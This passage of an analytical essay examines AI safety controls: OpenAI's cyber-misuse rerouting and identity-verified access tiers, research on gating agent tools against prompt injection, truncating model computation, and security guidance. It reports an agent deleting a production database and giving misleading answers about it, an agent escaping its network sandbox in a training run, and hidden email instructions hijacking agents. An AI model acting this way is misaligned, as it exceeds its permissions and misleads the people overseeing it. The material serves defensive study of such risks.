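The 47% counts as failures four scenarios that OpenAI never ran on GPT-5.2 Thinking. Excluding them narrows the gap from 33 points to 27, which is still large. In Irregular's tests, however, the supposedly weaker model did as well or better in every category. Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain some of this result.

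GPT-5.2 Thinking also followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly more closely than GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had made more helpful with legitimate security work. Some of the protection may therefore have come from GPT-5.2 Thinking refusing more requests. OpenAI could have achieved the same effect by making GPT-5.3-Codex stricter for flagged accounts.

### The misrouting of February 2026

When it launched the system, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers while it calibrated them. Within a week, users were complaining that they had lost access to the new model.

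On February 12, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower partway through the day. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response, as they described in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. Codex switched to GPT-5.2 again after they verified their identity.

In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted what appears to be the company's notice. It directed users to an identity check to regain access to the model and included a promise that Codex would, in the future, alert users when it rerouted them. Codex was displaying these alerts by late April, according to Vaughan.

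Some users attributed the February flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. The cause matters because fixing a bug ends the false flags it produced, whereas a classifier tuned to catch nearly every attack will keep flagging innocent people even when it works as designed.

### A silent downgrade during a long task

OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex for long jobs, and thezvi quotes a user whose runs stayed on track for more than eight hours. Suppose a developer starts an eight-hour run and leaves, and Codex switches to GPT-5.2 after three hours. The weaker model spends the remaining five hours building on code and plans it didn't write. When the developer returns, nothing in the files shows which model did which work. If a test fails, the developer may blame the instructions or the stronger model.

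The loss of quality from rerouting might be small. When OpenAI tested whether its models could reproduce real code changes from one of its internal projects, GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking. But the test consists of separate changes and does not cover switching models partway through a job.

Switching models can also remove safety training that the stronger model received. OpenAI had found that Codex models sometimes destroyed data when a user edited files during a run, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo such edits. thezvi reports that the rate at which successive models avoided destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then 88%. A request rerouted to GPT-5.2 lost the newest training, although extra instructions in the Codex software still applied. So this safeguard against misuse could make accidents more likely for an innocent user, who would not know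 to watch for them.

### Complaints after February

Reports of false positives continued. Vaughan cites complaints from April in Codex's public code repository, including one from a user who was reorganizing the interface of their own program and one from an entrant in a machine-learning competition. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists further complaints as of August. Users reported that a flag carried over to unrelated sessions, that logging out did not clear it, and that the identity check, which OpenAI had designed as the remedy for flagged users, sometimes failed on their accounts.

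The August list also includes individual words such as "token" and "secrets" as triggers, but this is probably a guess by the people affected. In the system OpenAI described in February, such words might lead the first classifier to pass a request to the second model, but that model was supposed to consider the context.

Users often had no way to find out what had triggered a warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer of ordinary business software described receiving a warning that did not identify the prompt or the rule involved. The developer, whose work included logins, backups and data exports, did not know what to change.

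Much of the work that caused trouble, according to these complaints, was routine programming that touches passwords, networks or private data. The complaints do not show how common false positives were, because people whose requests went through normally had no reason to post.

### Acting on a request or on an account

OpenAI had a good reason to track accounts. After studying severe attacks, it concluded that the danger lies more in sustained campaigns than in single actions. An attacker can divide a campaign into small steps that each look like low-risk work, so a system that judges every request separately may miss the pattern.

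Counting flags also filters out random errors. Suppose OpenAI restricted any account with five flags in a week, and a developer sent 2,000 harmless requests a week. If the monitor wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, the developer would average two false flags a week and have about a 5% chance of getting five or more in any given week.

But some developers get more false positives than others. Suppose another developer maintains a login system, and the monitor wrongly flags five of every 1,000 requests because the code resembles an attack. This developer would average ten false flags a week and have a 97% chance of reaching the limit. The error rate is five times as high, but a restriction is about 18 times as likely. Account-level limits therefore fall mainly on people whose honest work looks suspicious, and many of them are the defenders OpenAI wants to help.

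Rerouting a whole account also affects work where the stronger model posed no cyber risk. If Codex reroutes only a request about a login system, the developer gets one weaker answer, but if it reroutes the account, the developer also gets a weaker model for page layouts and documentation. OpenAI itself called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool".

Companies that build products on OpenAI's API face a similar problem with their own customers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, says that an entire organization can lose access to a High or Critical model because of suspicious traffic. If the company labels each request with a customer identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the customer responsible, after warnings and a human review. A blocked API request returns an error, so the developer's software can at least detect the failure.

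### GPT-5.6: checks first, a weaker model by choice

ChatGPT subscribers had lost access to both of the original models in Codex by June 2, when KenkoGeek (2026) asked on OpenAI's developer forum for GPT-5.3-Codex to come back.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how Codex handles suspicious requests. When someone uses Sol or Terra, the stronger models in the family, Codex may hold the response while it runs an additional safety check and displays a message about the delay. During the wait, the user may be able to retry with Luna, the smaller and faster model. If the response passes the check, the work continues on the same model. If it fails, Codex reports that it can't show the content. OpenAI says this control never switches models silently.

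This arrangement is better for long tasks because a developer who returns to a paused job has lost time but can trust that one model did all the work. The user, who knows what the task requires, also decides whether Luna is sufficient. They might accept Luna at once for renaming variables but prefer to wait when repairing a payment system.

Requests to Luna do not go through the additional checks, so an attacker can choose Luna too. The arrangement is safe only if Luna's help would make little difference to a serious attack, or if its other safeguards stop the request.

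OpenAI still applies a measure to whole accounts, but a milder one. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the additional checks may run on everything it sends to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. Activity in Codex can also trigger checks in ChatGPT. The measure is temporary, though new flags can extend it. A falsely flagged user mostly loses time rather than access to the stronger model.

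### Trusted Access and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber together with the rerouting system in February. Ordinary users had access to GPT-5.3-Codex by default, but those who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access to its advanced abilities. In April OpenAI gave vetted organizations and researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often.

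The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI describes in its troubleshooting guide what each level opens up.

| Approval | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| None | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards on the stronger Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
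| Daybreak Red and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, only from network addresses registered in advance |

OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the next level up. It requires more evidence of trustworthiness before it relaxes the safeguards on a more capable model. This applies least privilege to capability, because OpenAI treats access to a strong model as a permission it grants to particular people for particular work.

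### Identity checks compared with a weaker model

A defender and an attacker can make the same request. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in. Giving both a weaker model leaves the defender worse off. An identity check provides information about the person making the request and makes it easier to hold them responsible later.

It also puts a heavy burden on honest users. In February, a subscriber complained in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that the check required government identification and a selfie video. Individual Daybreak users now also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and people under 18 or in unsupported regions cannot join. The key makes approved accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't show what their owners intend.

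Verification can let in malicious users and shut out legitimate ones. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a malicious person might pass, or return under a new identity after a ban. More recently, it found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. An identity check that wrongly flags a professional can therefore shut them out for longer than a flag on one request would.

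Verification is still the better tool for people who do security work regularly, since they need the stronger model's abilities and will use it for months, which makes applying worth the effort. A developer who triggers the monitor twice a year is unlikely to buy a security key just for that, and is better served by a visible offer of a weaker model. OpenAI still uses both methods, and its safety controls may block even an approved Daybreak user's request or send it to a fallback model.

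## Two research systems that limit tools or computation

The fallbacks at Anthropic and OpenAI replace one whole model with another. Two research papers from 2026 propose finer controls. One method hides individual tools from an agent until it needs them and is authorized to use them, and the other reduces how much a single model can compute on a given request. Both papers present their method as least privilege for AI and use the phrase "capability minimization".

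*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides tools from a model. This is ordinary least privilege, since it restricts what the model may do without changing its abilities. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts the model's computation, which is much closer to using a weaker model.

### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating works

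An agent normally sees every tool its developer has connected. An agent asked to summarize an email can also see the tools for sending and deleting mail. Before each step, Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), chooses which tools the agent can see.

The developer first writes a contract for each tool, listing the information it needs, what it produces, its cost, its risk level and the authorization it requires. Tools that only search, read or summarize are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools that send, delete, share or pay are high-risk. When two annotators disagreed about a tool's risk level, Iyer and Babu used the higher one.

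RACG then looks for a chain of tools that leads from what the agent already knows to what the user wants, and shows the agent only the next tool in the chain. This part comes from an earlier filter by the same researchers. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of moving a dentist appointment. The agent sees the calendar search tool first, because it can't update an appointment it hasn't found. It never sees the tools for creating or deleting appointments.

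The earlier filter treats a search and a money transfer alike. RACG adds a penalty for risk, so that each chain's score is

number of steps + *λ* × total risk

A medium-risk tool adds 1 to the total risk and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets *λ*, and RACG picks the chain with the lowest score. At the default *λ* of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so RACG prefers a chain of three low-risk steps, which scores 3. If *λ* were 0.25, the high-risk step would score 2, and RACG would pick it instead.

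RACG also gates medium-risk and high-risk tools, showing one only if it is next in the chain and the system has a record of the required authorization. If the record is missing, RACG shows a tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If there is no such tool, RACG stops and requests outside help.

### Sending an email

Suppose a user writes, "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it." The sending tool requires a record that the recipient is confirmed.

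1. The agent knows only the folder and Dana's name, so RACG shows it the search tool.
2. Once the agent has found the message, RACG shows it the reading tool.
3. Reading the message creates the record that the recipient is confirmed. RACG then shows the drafting tool.
4. When the draft exists, RACG shows the sending tool.

If the user had asked only for a summary, the chain would have ended with the summarizing tool, and the sending tool would not have appeared. This gives the email summarizer in OWASP's example the same protection as a read-only plug-in, but the agent can still send mail when a user asks it to.

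The gate depends on an authorization record, which in step 3 must come from verified information about the message, not from its text. RACG lets only trusted sources create these records, such as a user confirmation or a system check. An email containing the text "the user has approved this payment" might mislead the model, but it doesn't open the gate.

The agent is still vulnerable at step 4, when it can send mail and has already read the email, including any instructions hidden in it. A hidden instruction could make it send the draft to a different address, because RACG decides whether the sending tool is visible but doesn't check the address the agent enters. Iyer and Babu list such attacks among those their method does not prevent. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this problem within-tool hijacking and substantially reduces it on the public benchmark AgentDojo.

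### Attack results and the seven-model test

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark of 182 office tasks and 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a high-risk tool looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it. They attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded injections, for a total of 240 attacks. To simulate the worst case, they used a simple program as the agent, which obeyed every injection whose target tool was visible to it.

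| How the system chooses visible tools | Medium-risk and high-risk tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Shows ten tools that match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Shows every tool the agent has the information to use | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Earlier filter, without risk levels | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
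| RACG | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. The earlier filter had already hidden nearly all the risky tools, and RACG stopped the remaining attacks. The 25% success rate against the earlier filter comes from 20 tasks that Iyer and Babu designed to contain a risky shortcut, so it doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in real offices.

With the risk penalty *λ* set to 0.5, RACG still blocked every attack but completed only 89% of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, it chose the risky shortcut, and the gate then blocked the tool. It completed all the tasks when *λ* was 1 or more.

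Iyer and Babu repeated the test with seven hosted models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's lighter Nova 2 Lite. Every model made the targeted high-risk call in 25% of attacks with the earlier filter and in none with RACG. All seven still completed the tasks that required authorization under RACG. RACG used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, 17% more than the earlier filter, because it sometimes needs an extra step to obtain authorization.

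The seven models probably got identical results because they had little to decide. The filter usually shows one tool, and the test forced a tool choice on every model whose interface allowed it. The results show that the gate works as designed with real models, but they provide little evidence of how those models would behave with several tools and the option to stop.

The defense fails if untrusted content can create an authorization record. When Iyer and Babu allowed this, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, as often as without the gate. A tool assigned too low a risk level could also get past the gate. The software that runs the tools also has to reject calls to hidden tools, because a model might guess their names.

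In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited common software for building agents, namely LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none checks the specific values in each call, such as a payment amount, before running it.

RACG also judges each tool separately, although tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that can read a confidential file and search the web could leak the file's contents in a search query. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists limiting such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes forbidding certain combinations of permissions. Noyan has released 600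 sample workplace requests, labeled with the permissions each one needs, but has not yet shown that the design works.

### One model with adjustable privilege

Rauba and colleagues note that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge to answer them, and that a user who finds the right prompt may extract it. They therefore define privilege as the internal computation a model can use while it handles a request. An operator can lower the privilege to weaken the model for one request, then restore the full model for the next.

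The design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, *g*. An enforcer runs the model at that level. For the same question about a hazardous chemical, the allocator could choose a high level for a cleared researcher and a low one for a member of the public.

The allocator's objective is to choose *g*(*x*) for each request *x* so as to

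minimize the average of *g*(*x*), while keeping average quality at or above *u*₀

Here *u*₀ is the quality the operator requires. This closely resembles the principle of the least capable sufficient model, except that the choice is between settings of one model rather than between separate models. But the required quality is an average, as it is for most routers, so a system can meet it while consistently failing on one kind of request.

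### How truncation limits what a model can compute

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Rauba and colleagues' Nested Least-Privilege Networks rewrite selected matrices as a sum of simple parts in a fixed order:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g_*a*_g_

Each *b* is a column of numbers and each *a* is a row. At privilege *g*, the model uses only the first *g* parts.

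Take a tiny layer that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and produces two outputs. It has two parts.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 3*x* + 3*y* | 3*x* + 3*y* |
| Part 2 | *x* − *y* | −*x* + *y* |
| Both parts (*g* = 2) | 4*x* + 2*y* | 2*x* + 4*y* |

With both parts, the input (1, 0) gives (4, 2) and the input (0, 1) gives (2, 4). With only part 1, both inputs give (3, 3), so the output no longer depends on which number was larger. The input (1, 1) gives (6, 6) either way, because the truncated layer can still add the two numbers even though it can't compare them.

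No input can make the truncated layer produce (4, 2), because its two outputs are always equal. But a model that refuses still contains the full computation, and another prompt might trigger it.

Simply removing parts from an existing model damages it badly and unpredictably. Rauba and colleagues therefore trained their models further, using both the full matrix and a randomly shortened version of it at each step. Performance then declined gradually as they removed parts.

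### Results on small models

They tested three models with between half a billion and about one billion parameters: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were simple puzzles, such as checking whether a string of letters contains a shorter one. On that puzzle, Pythia-1B got the following results, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| How the allocator sets privilege | Accuracy | Average number of parts used |
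|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 100% | 2,048 |
| One fixed level, chosen on sample questions | 92% | 597 |
| Starts at the minimum and rises in steps while the model is uncertain | 89% | 291 |
| Starts at the minimum and jumps to the maximum if the model is uncertain | 90% | 859 |
| Always the minimum | 76% | 128 |

Raising privilege in steps used about a seventh of the full privilege, but the model got 11% of the questions wrong and had to process the harder ones several times. This method is a cascade inside a single model. Like other cascades, it would increase the model's ability whenever the weak setting was not enough to help an attacker.

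The number of parts is also a poor measure of ability. With the minimum of 128 parts, Llama-3.2-1B still solved 97% of the same puzzles, compared with Pythia's 76%. An operator would have to test each model to learn which abilities a given level removes.

The most interesting experiment for safety tried to suppress one subject and keep the others. Rauba and colleagues added nested matrices to Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on about a billion tokens of general text. They tested it on MMLU exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. They then used an automated search to find layers they could truncate to lower the chemistry score, with a penalty if any other subject fell by more than one percentage point.

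The search found combinations that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little effect on the other subjects. A developer can't do this by switching to a smaller general model. But suppressing all of chemistry also removes what a student or a pharmacist needs, and a lower exam score doesn't prove that a model can no longer help with a dangerous synthesis.

Rauba and colleagues also checked whether truncation removes an ability or only hides it. They asked Pythia-1B whether sets of brackets were balanced, but told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At high privilege, a simple program could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. At 64 parts or fewer, the program did little better than chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

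This supports the claim that truncation removes ability, but only when the whole model is truncated. At that level, the model could no longer solve the puzzle when asked normally either. The test doesn't show that the model with suppressed chemistry had lost its chemistry knowledge. Rauba and colleagues warn that suppressed abilities may return with clever prompting or further training, and call the interface a tool for studying the problem, not a guarantee of safety.

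### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method in which developers prepare for removal from the start of training. They add small modules to a model and train each one mainly on a single subject, such as virology. An operator can then delete the virology module for the public and keep it for a vetted laboratory. Roland and colleagues criticize current tiered access because it gives users without full access "a weaker model across the board".

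The tested models had 50 million to five billion parameters. Scores measure a model's knowledge of a subject against an ordinary model partway through training, so 0.54 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did after 54% of its training. In the 800-million-parameter models, removing modules lowered the average score on the removed subjects to 0.54, about the same as never training on those subjects. General performance stayed at 0.96.

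The removal also withstood an attack fairly well. Further training on a small amount of the removed material raised the score to 0.63, compared with a rise from 0.46 to 0.91 for a method that tries to make a finished model forget.

However, the scores behind this average varied widely by subject. With only the virology module active, the model scored 0.07 on a specialized programming language, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Much of the cybersecurity ability thus remained, presumably because it overlaps with general knowledge of computers.

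When a module was removed, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, but they were still better at the removed subject than smaller models. A large model without its virology module could therefore still exceed a fixed danger threshold. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used the method in its products.

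### Limiting tools, computation and choice of model

| | Hiding tools (RACG) | Truncating computation (nested networks) | Choosing a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The actions an agent can take | What one model can compute on a request | The general ability of the model doing the task |
| How to check it | Inspect the tool contracts and confirm that the system rejects hidden tools | Count the parts in use, then test which abilities remain | Test the model for each danger |
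| Main costs | Writing and maintaining contracts; extra steps for authorization | Further training; repeated processing of hard requests | More mistakes on hard tasks, though each call is usually cheaper |
| If the model misbehaves | Hidden tools stay out of reach, but the model can misuse visible ones | The limit holds if the model cannot influence the allocator | The model has less skill but keeps all its permissions |

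Hiding tools is the easiest of these limits to verify. A reviewer can read a contract and see that the sending tool requires confirmation, without predicting how any model will behave. With the other two limits, the reviewer can see which model or setting is in use but has to test what it can do.

Truncating a model also requires access to its weights, which most companies that rent models through an API don't have. They can still hide tools from a model and choose between models.

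Using a weaker model does not remove the need to limit its tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models tasks and six tools, three narrow and three with broader powers, any of which could do the job. Qwen3-8B used a broader tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in about a third of cases, so size was not the only factor.

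Temporary tool errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only five of 544 cases, but in another 35 it did so after two narrow tools had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It made Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to refuse them, but the model's unnecessary use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A developer who switches to a small model and leaves its permissions unchanged may therefore get an agent that uses broader tools than it needs.

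In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attackers tried to make agents built on four models misuse their permissions. On average, they succeeded in 91% of attempts when the agents decided step by step and in 79% when the agents planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

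If a model has a bad goal, the controls should not depend on its cooperation. RACG's gate runs outside the model, so a hidden tool stays hidden whatever the model's goal, unless the model is skilled enough to break the software that enforces the limit. Rauba and colleagues' experiments with rising privilege are weaker in this respect because the allocator relied on the model's uncertainty, so a model could get more computation by appearing unsure. An operator could avoid this by setting the privilege level from information the model doesn't control, such as the user's verified role.

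The most useful limit depends on the harm. Hiding tools does not stop a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen, and truncation may not stop an agent from forwarding a private email. Breaking into a network takes both skill and access, so an operator can reduce that risk by limiting either one.

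## Lab policies and security standards: where a capability rule would fit

Organizations that run AI agents already have written rules that use the words "least" and "minimum", and most of these limit what an agent can access or what it may do without approval. A rule requiring the least capable sufficient model would limit the capability of the model itself, so anyone adding it to a policy has to know what the existing documents cover.

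### OWASP's advice on agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It traces the weakness to too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, and none of its remedies involves the choice of model.

A developer can follow this advice, for example by removing an agent's "send" function, without predicting whether the next failure will come from a hallucination or an attack. OWASP also recommends that an agent act with the permissions of the person it serves. An agent that reads one employee's documents should not log in with an account that can open everyone's.

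For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) checked experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in the announcement that the experts' rankings matched the incident data most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury's advice was to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list of ten risks for agents, from hijacked goals to "rogue agents". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's framework for agents includes a principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Autonomy is different from ability. A chess program that waits for approval before every move has almost no autonomy, but it may still beat any human player.

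In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) recommends narrow tool scopes, sandboxes, approval of individual actions and thorough logs. His example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. Deleting a database takes permission but hardly any skill, so least agency would have helped here, and a weaker model probably would not have.

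### Government and cloud guidance

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The U.S. agency CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, emergent behaviors and gaps in accountability among the risks. The agencies advise organizations never to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

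That advice limits what agents can access and the kind of work they do, but it is also relevant to the choice of model. A weaker model's extra mistakes do the least harm on low-risk tasks, so an organization that follows the guidance should be able to use a smaller model for many of its agents' tasks.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* gives more detailed instructions. An agent starts with no permissions, and the developer adds only those that each task requires. The agent's credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

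Cloudflare's proposal goes further. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock wants to "make the agent's capability smaller", where "capability" means access. In one example, a finance agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary. Once the agent has read protected data, the system cuts off outside destinations for the rest of the task, and the agent cannot restore them. These limits would be the same for any model, strong or weak.

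### What the labs' frameworks limit

AI companies' safety frameworks take a model's capabilities into account. For example, OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex under its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began with a similar approach, in which the company defines dangerous capability levels in advance and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends monitoring and access control in case training fails to align a model.

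A threshold of this kind determines what a company must do before it uses or releases a strong model, but not which jobs need that model. A company could meet every threshold and still use its strongest model for tasks a weaker one could do, such as correcting spelling.

Some of the labs' advice to customers comes closer to the principle. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for work such as summaries and database queries, and OpenAI may offer Codex users the smaller Luna while a safety check delays a stronger model. These are product suggestions that customers can ignore without breaking any rule.

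| Rule or practice | What it limits | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Tools, permissions and unapproved actions | What the task needs |
| Least agency | Autonomy | What the task needs |
| Joint government guidance | Access, and the kinds of work agents do | Sensitivity and risk |
| Preparedness Framework | Use and release without safeguards | The model's dangerous abilities |
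| OpenAI's Daybreak program | Who can use advanced cyber abilities | The user's verified identity and approval |
| Fable's fallback | Strength of the model | Subject of the request |
| Capability rule | Strength of the model | What the task needs |

The capability rule would apply the test that OWASP uses for permissions to the property that the labs' frameworks measure.

### Internal use

Employees of AI companies can use models that the public cannot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

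A model that works alone for a long time is harder to test in advance. OpenAI reported that the internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It concluded that persistence makes such models useful but also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

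Under a capability rule, OpenAI's staff would save that model for open-ended problems and use an ordinary one for tasks such as relabeling a chart. The unfamiliar model would run for fewer hours with access to company systems. But OpenAI discovered the unwanted behavior by letting staff use the model, so less use would also mean fewer chances to find faults before release. The rule should therefore allow monitored trials on ordinary work.

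### The case for a capability rule

People often set permissions wrongly. AWS warns developers against granting broad permissions for convenience, and against widening an agent's access after every error without checking whether the agent needed it. Silverlock notes that the people in charge may grant too much access just to avoid support requests. A limit on the model's capability still applies in these cases, because a mistake in a permissions file does not make a small model better at breaking into computers.

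Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and 20 of them have a permission they should not have. If a strong model with a bad goal would exploit the mistake half the time and a weak one 5% of the time, the company can expect ten breaches with the strong model and one with the weak one. Using the weak model doesn't reduce breaches if exploiting the mistake takes no skill, as when the permission lets an agent delete a database.

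Anthropic's tests of secret harmful tasks suggest that a weaker model is also less able to devise a harmful plan and hide it. Permissions cannot replace this benefit, because an agent needs some access to do its job and may misuse it in ways nobody anticipated.

The rule often saves money too, which is unusual for a safety measure. A company that wouldn't pay for an extra monitor may willingly move its email summaries to a cheaper model. The saving is not certain, since retries and human review can cost more than the model calls.

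### Objections and replies

It is hard to verify that a model is sufficient for a task. Routers are poor at predicting which questions a weak model will get wrong, and Hu and colleagues found that the cheapest setup to pass a test often failed the same standard later. Least privilege has a similar problem. As Silverlock puts it, "Someone has to decide what 'least' means." Silverlock's answer is to review records of past tasks. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If the system keeps refusing an action and the work keeps failing, a person considers allowing the action.

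The comparison fails in one important respect, because reviewers can find missing permissions much more easily than missing ability. The system logs a refusal when an agent lacks a permission, but a model that lacks the ability to answer a question may produce a fluent wrong answer, which the system will log as a completed task. This is a reason to apply the rule first to work that software or a person can check easily, such as filling in a form from a document, and to leave out work such as medical advice until there is a reliable way to detect errors.

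Critics also point out that weaker models make more mistakes. This objection holds if a model is judged sufficient only by its average score. If the standard accounts for the damage an error would do, a model that makes too many serious errors is not sufficient, and the rule requires a stronger one. Hospitals may then use much the same models as before, while an office that mostly summarizes meetings may switch to much weaker ones.

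Manipulation is a harder problem because smaller models in a family are often more vulnerable to prompt injection, and a developer who tests only the quality of summaries will not notice. The test of sufficiency therefore has to include attacks in the setting where the model will be used, since Haiku 5.5's resistance varied widely between settings. If no small model passes, the developer can use a larger one or remove the tools that make a successful attack harmful.

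Whether commercial pressure favors strong default models depends on who pays to run them. A provider that charges by the token earns more when customers use an expensive model, while one that charges a flat subscription, or nothing, saves money when users get a cheap one. OpenAI removed ChatGPT's automatic switching to reasoning models for free users after more of them had begun reaching those models. Inside a company, an employee who doesn't see the bill and is judged on results has an incentive to pick the strongest model. A written rule would matter most there, because neither price nor habit pushes the employee towards a smaller one.

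### Relative and absolute limits

Under this principle, a company chooses the weakest available model that is good enough, but the available models keep getting stronger. In November 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A company that had kept Astra for its hardest work and used the cheaper line for everything else would now have the general ability of the old frontier model in its everyday tools, even though its policy hadn't changed.

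Routine upgrades can also introduce dangerous abilities. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, but not Haiku 4.5, as able to help with a biological or chemical weapon, so a rule telling staff to "use Haiku for email" would have moved them to a model in that category when Haiku was upgraded.

An absolute limit needs a second condition besides sufficiency. Let *dₖ(m)* be the measured ability of model *m* in danger *k*, such as hacking or biology, and let *Lₖ* be the most the operator will accept without extra safeguards. The operator then also requires

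*dₖ(m)* ≤ *Lₖ* for every danger *k*

The limit has to refer to ability rather than price, size or training computation, because all three fall for a given level of ability as developers improve their methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computation, while the Preparedness Framework does not.

An absolute limit also has a drawback, because if every model on sale eventually exceeds *Lₖ*, no model may summarize an email without extra safeguards, even though that task involves no biology. The operator would then have to rely on classifiers, checks on users or narrow models trained without the dangerous material. The labs' frameworks already attach safeguards to strong models. A relative rule would complement these frameworks by reducing how often people use those models.

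### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

Recent incidents at the labs test what each kind of limit can prevent. On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

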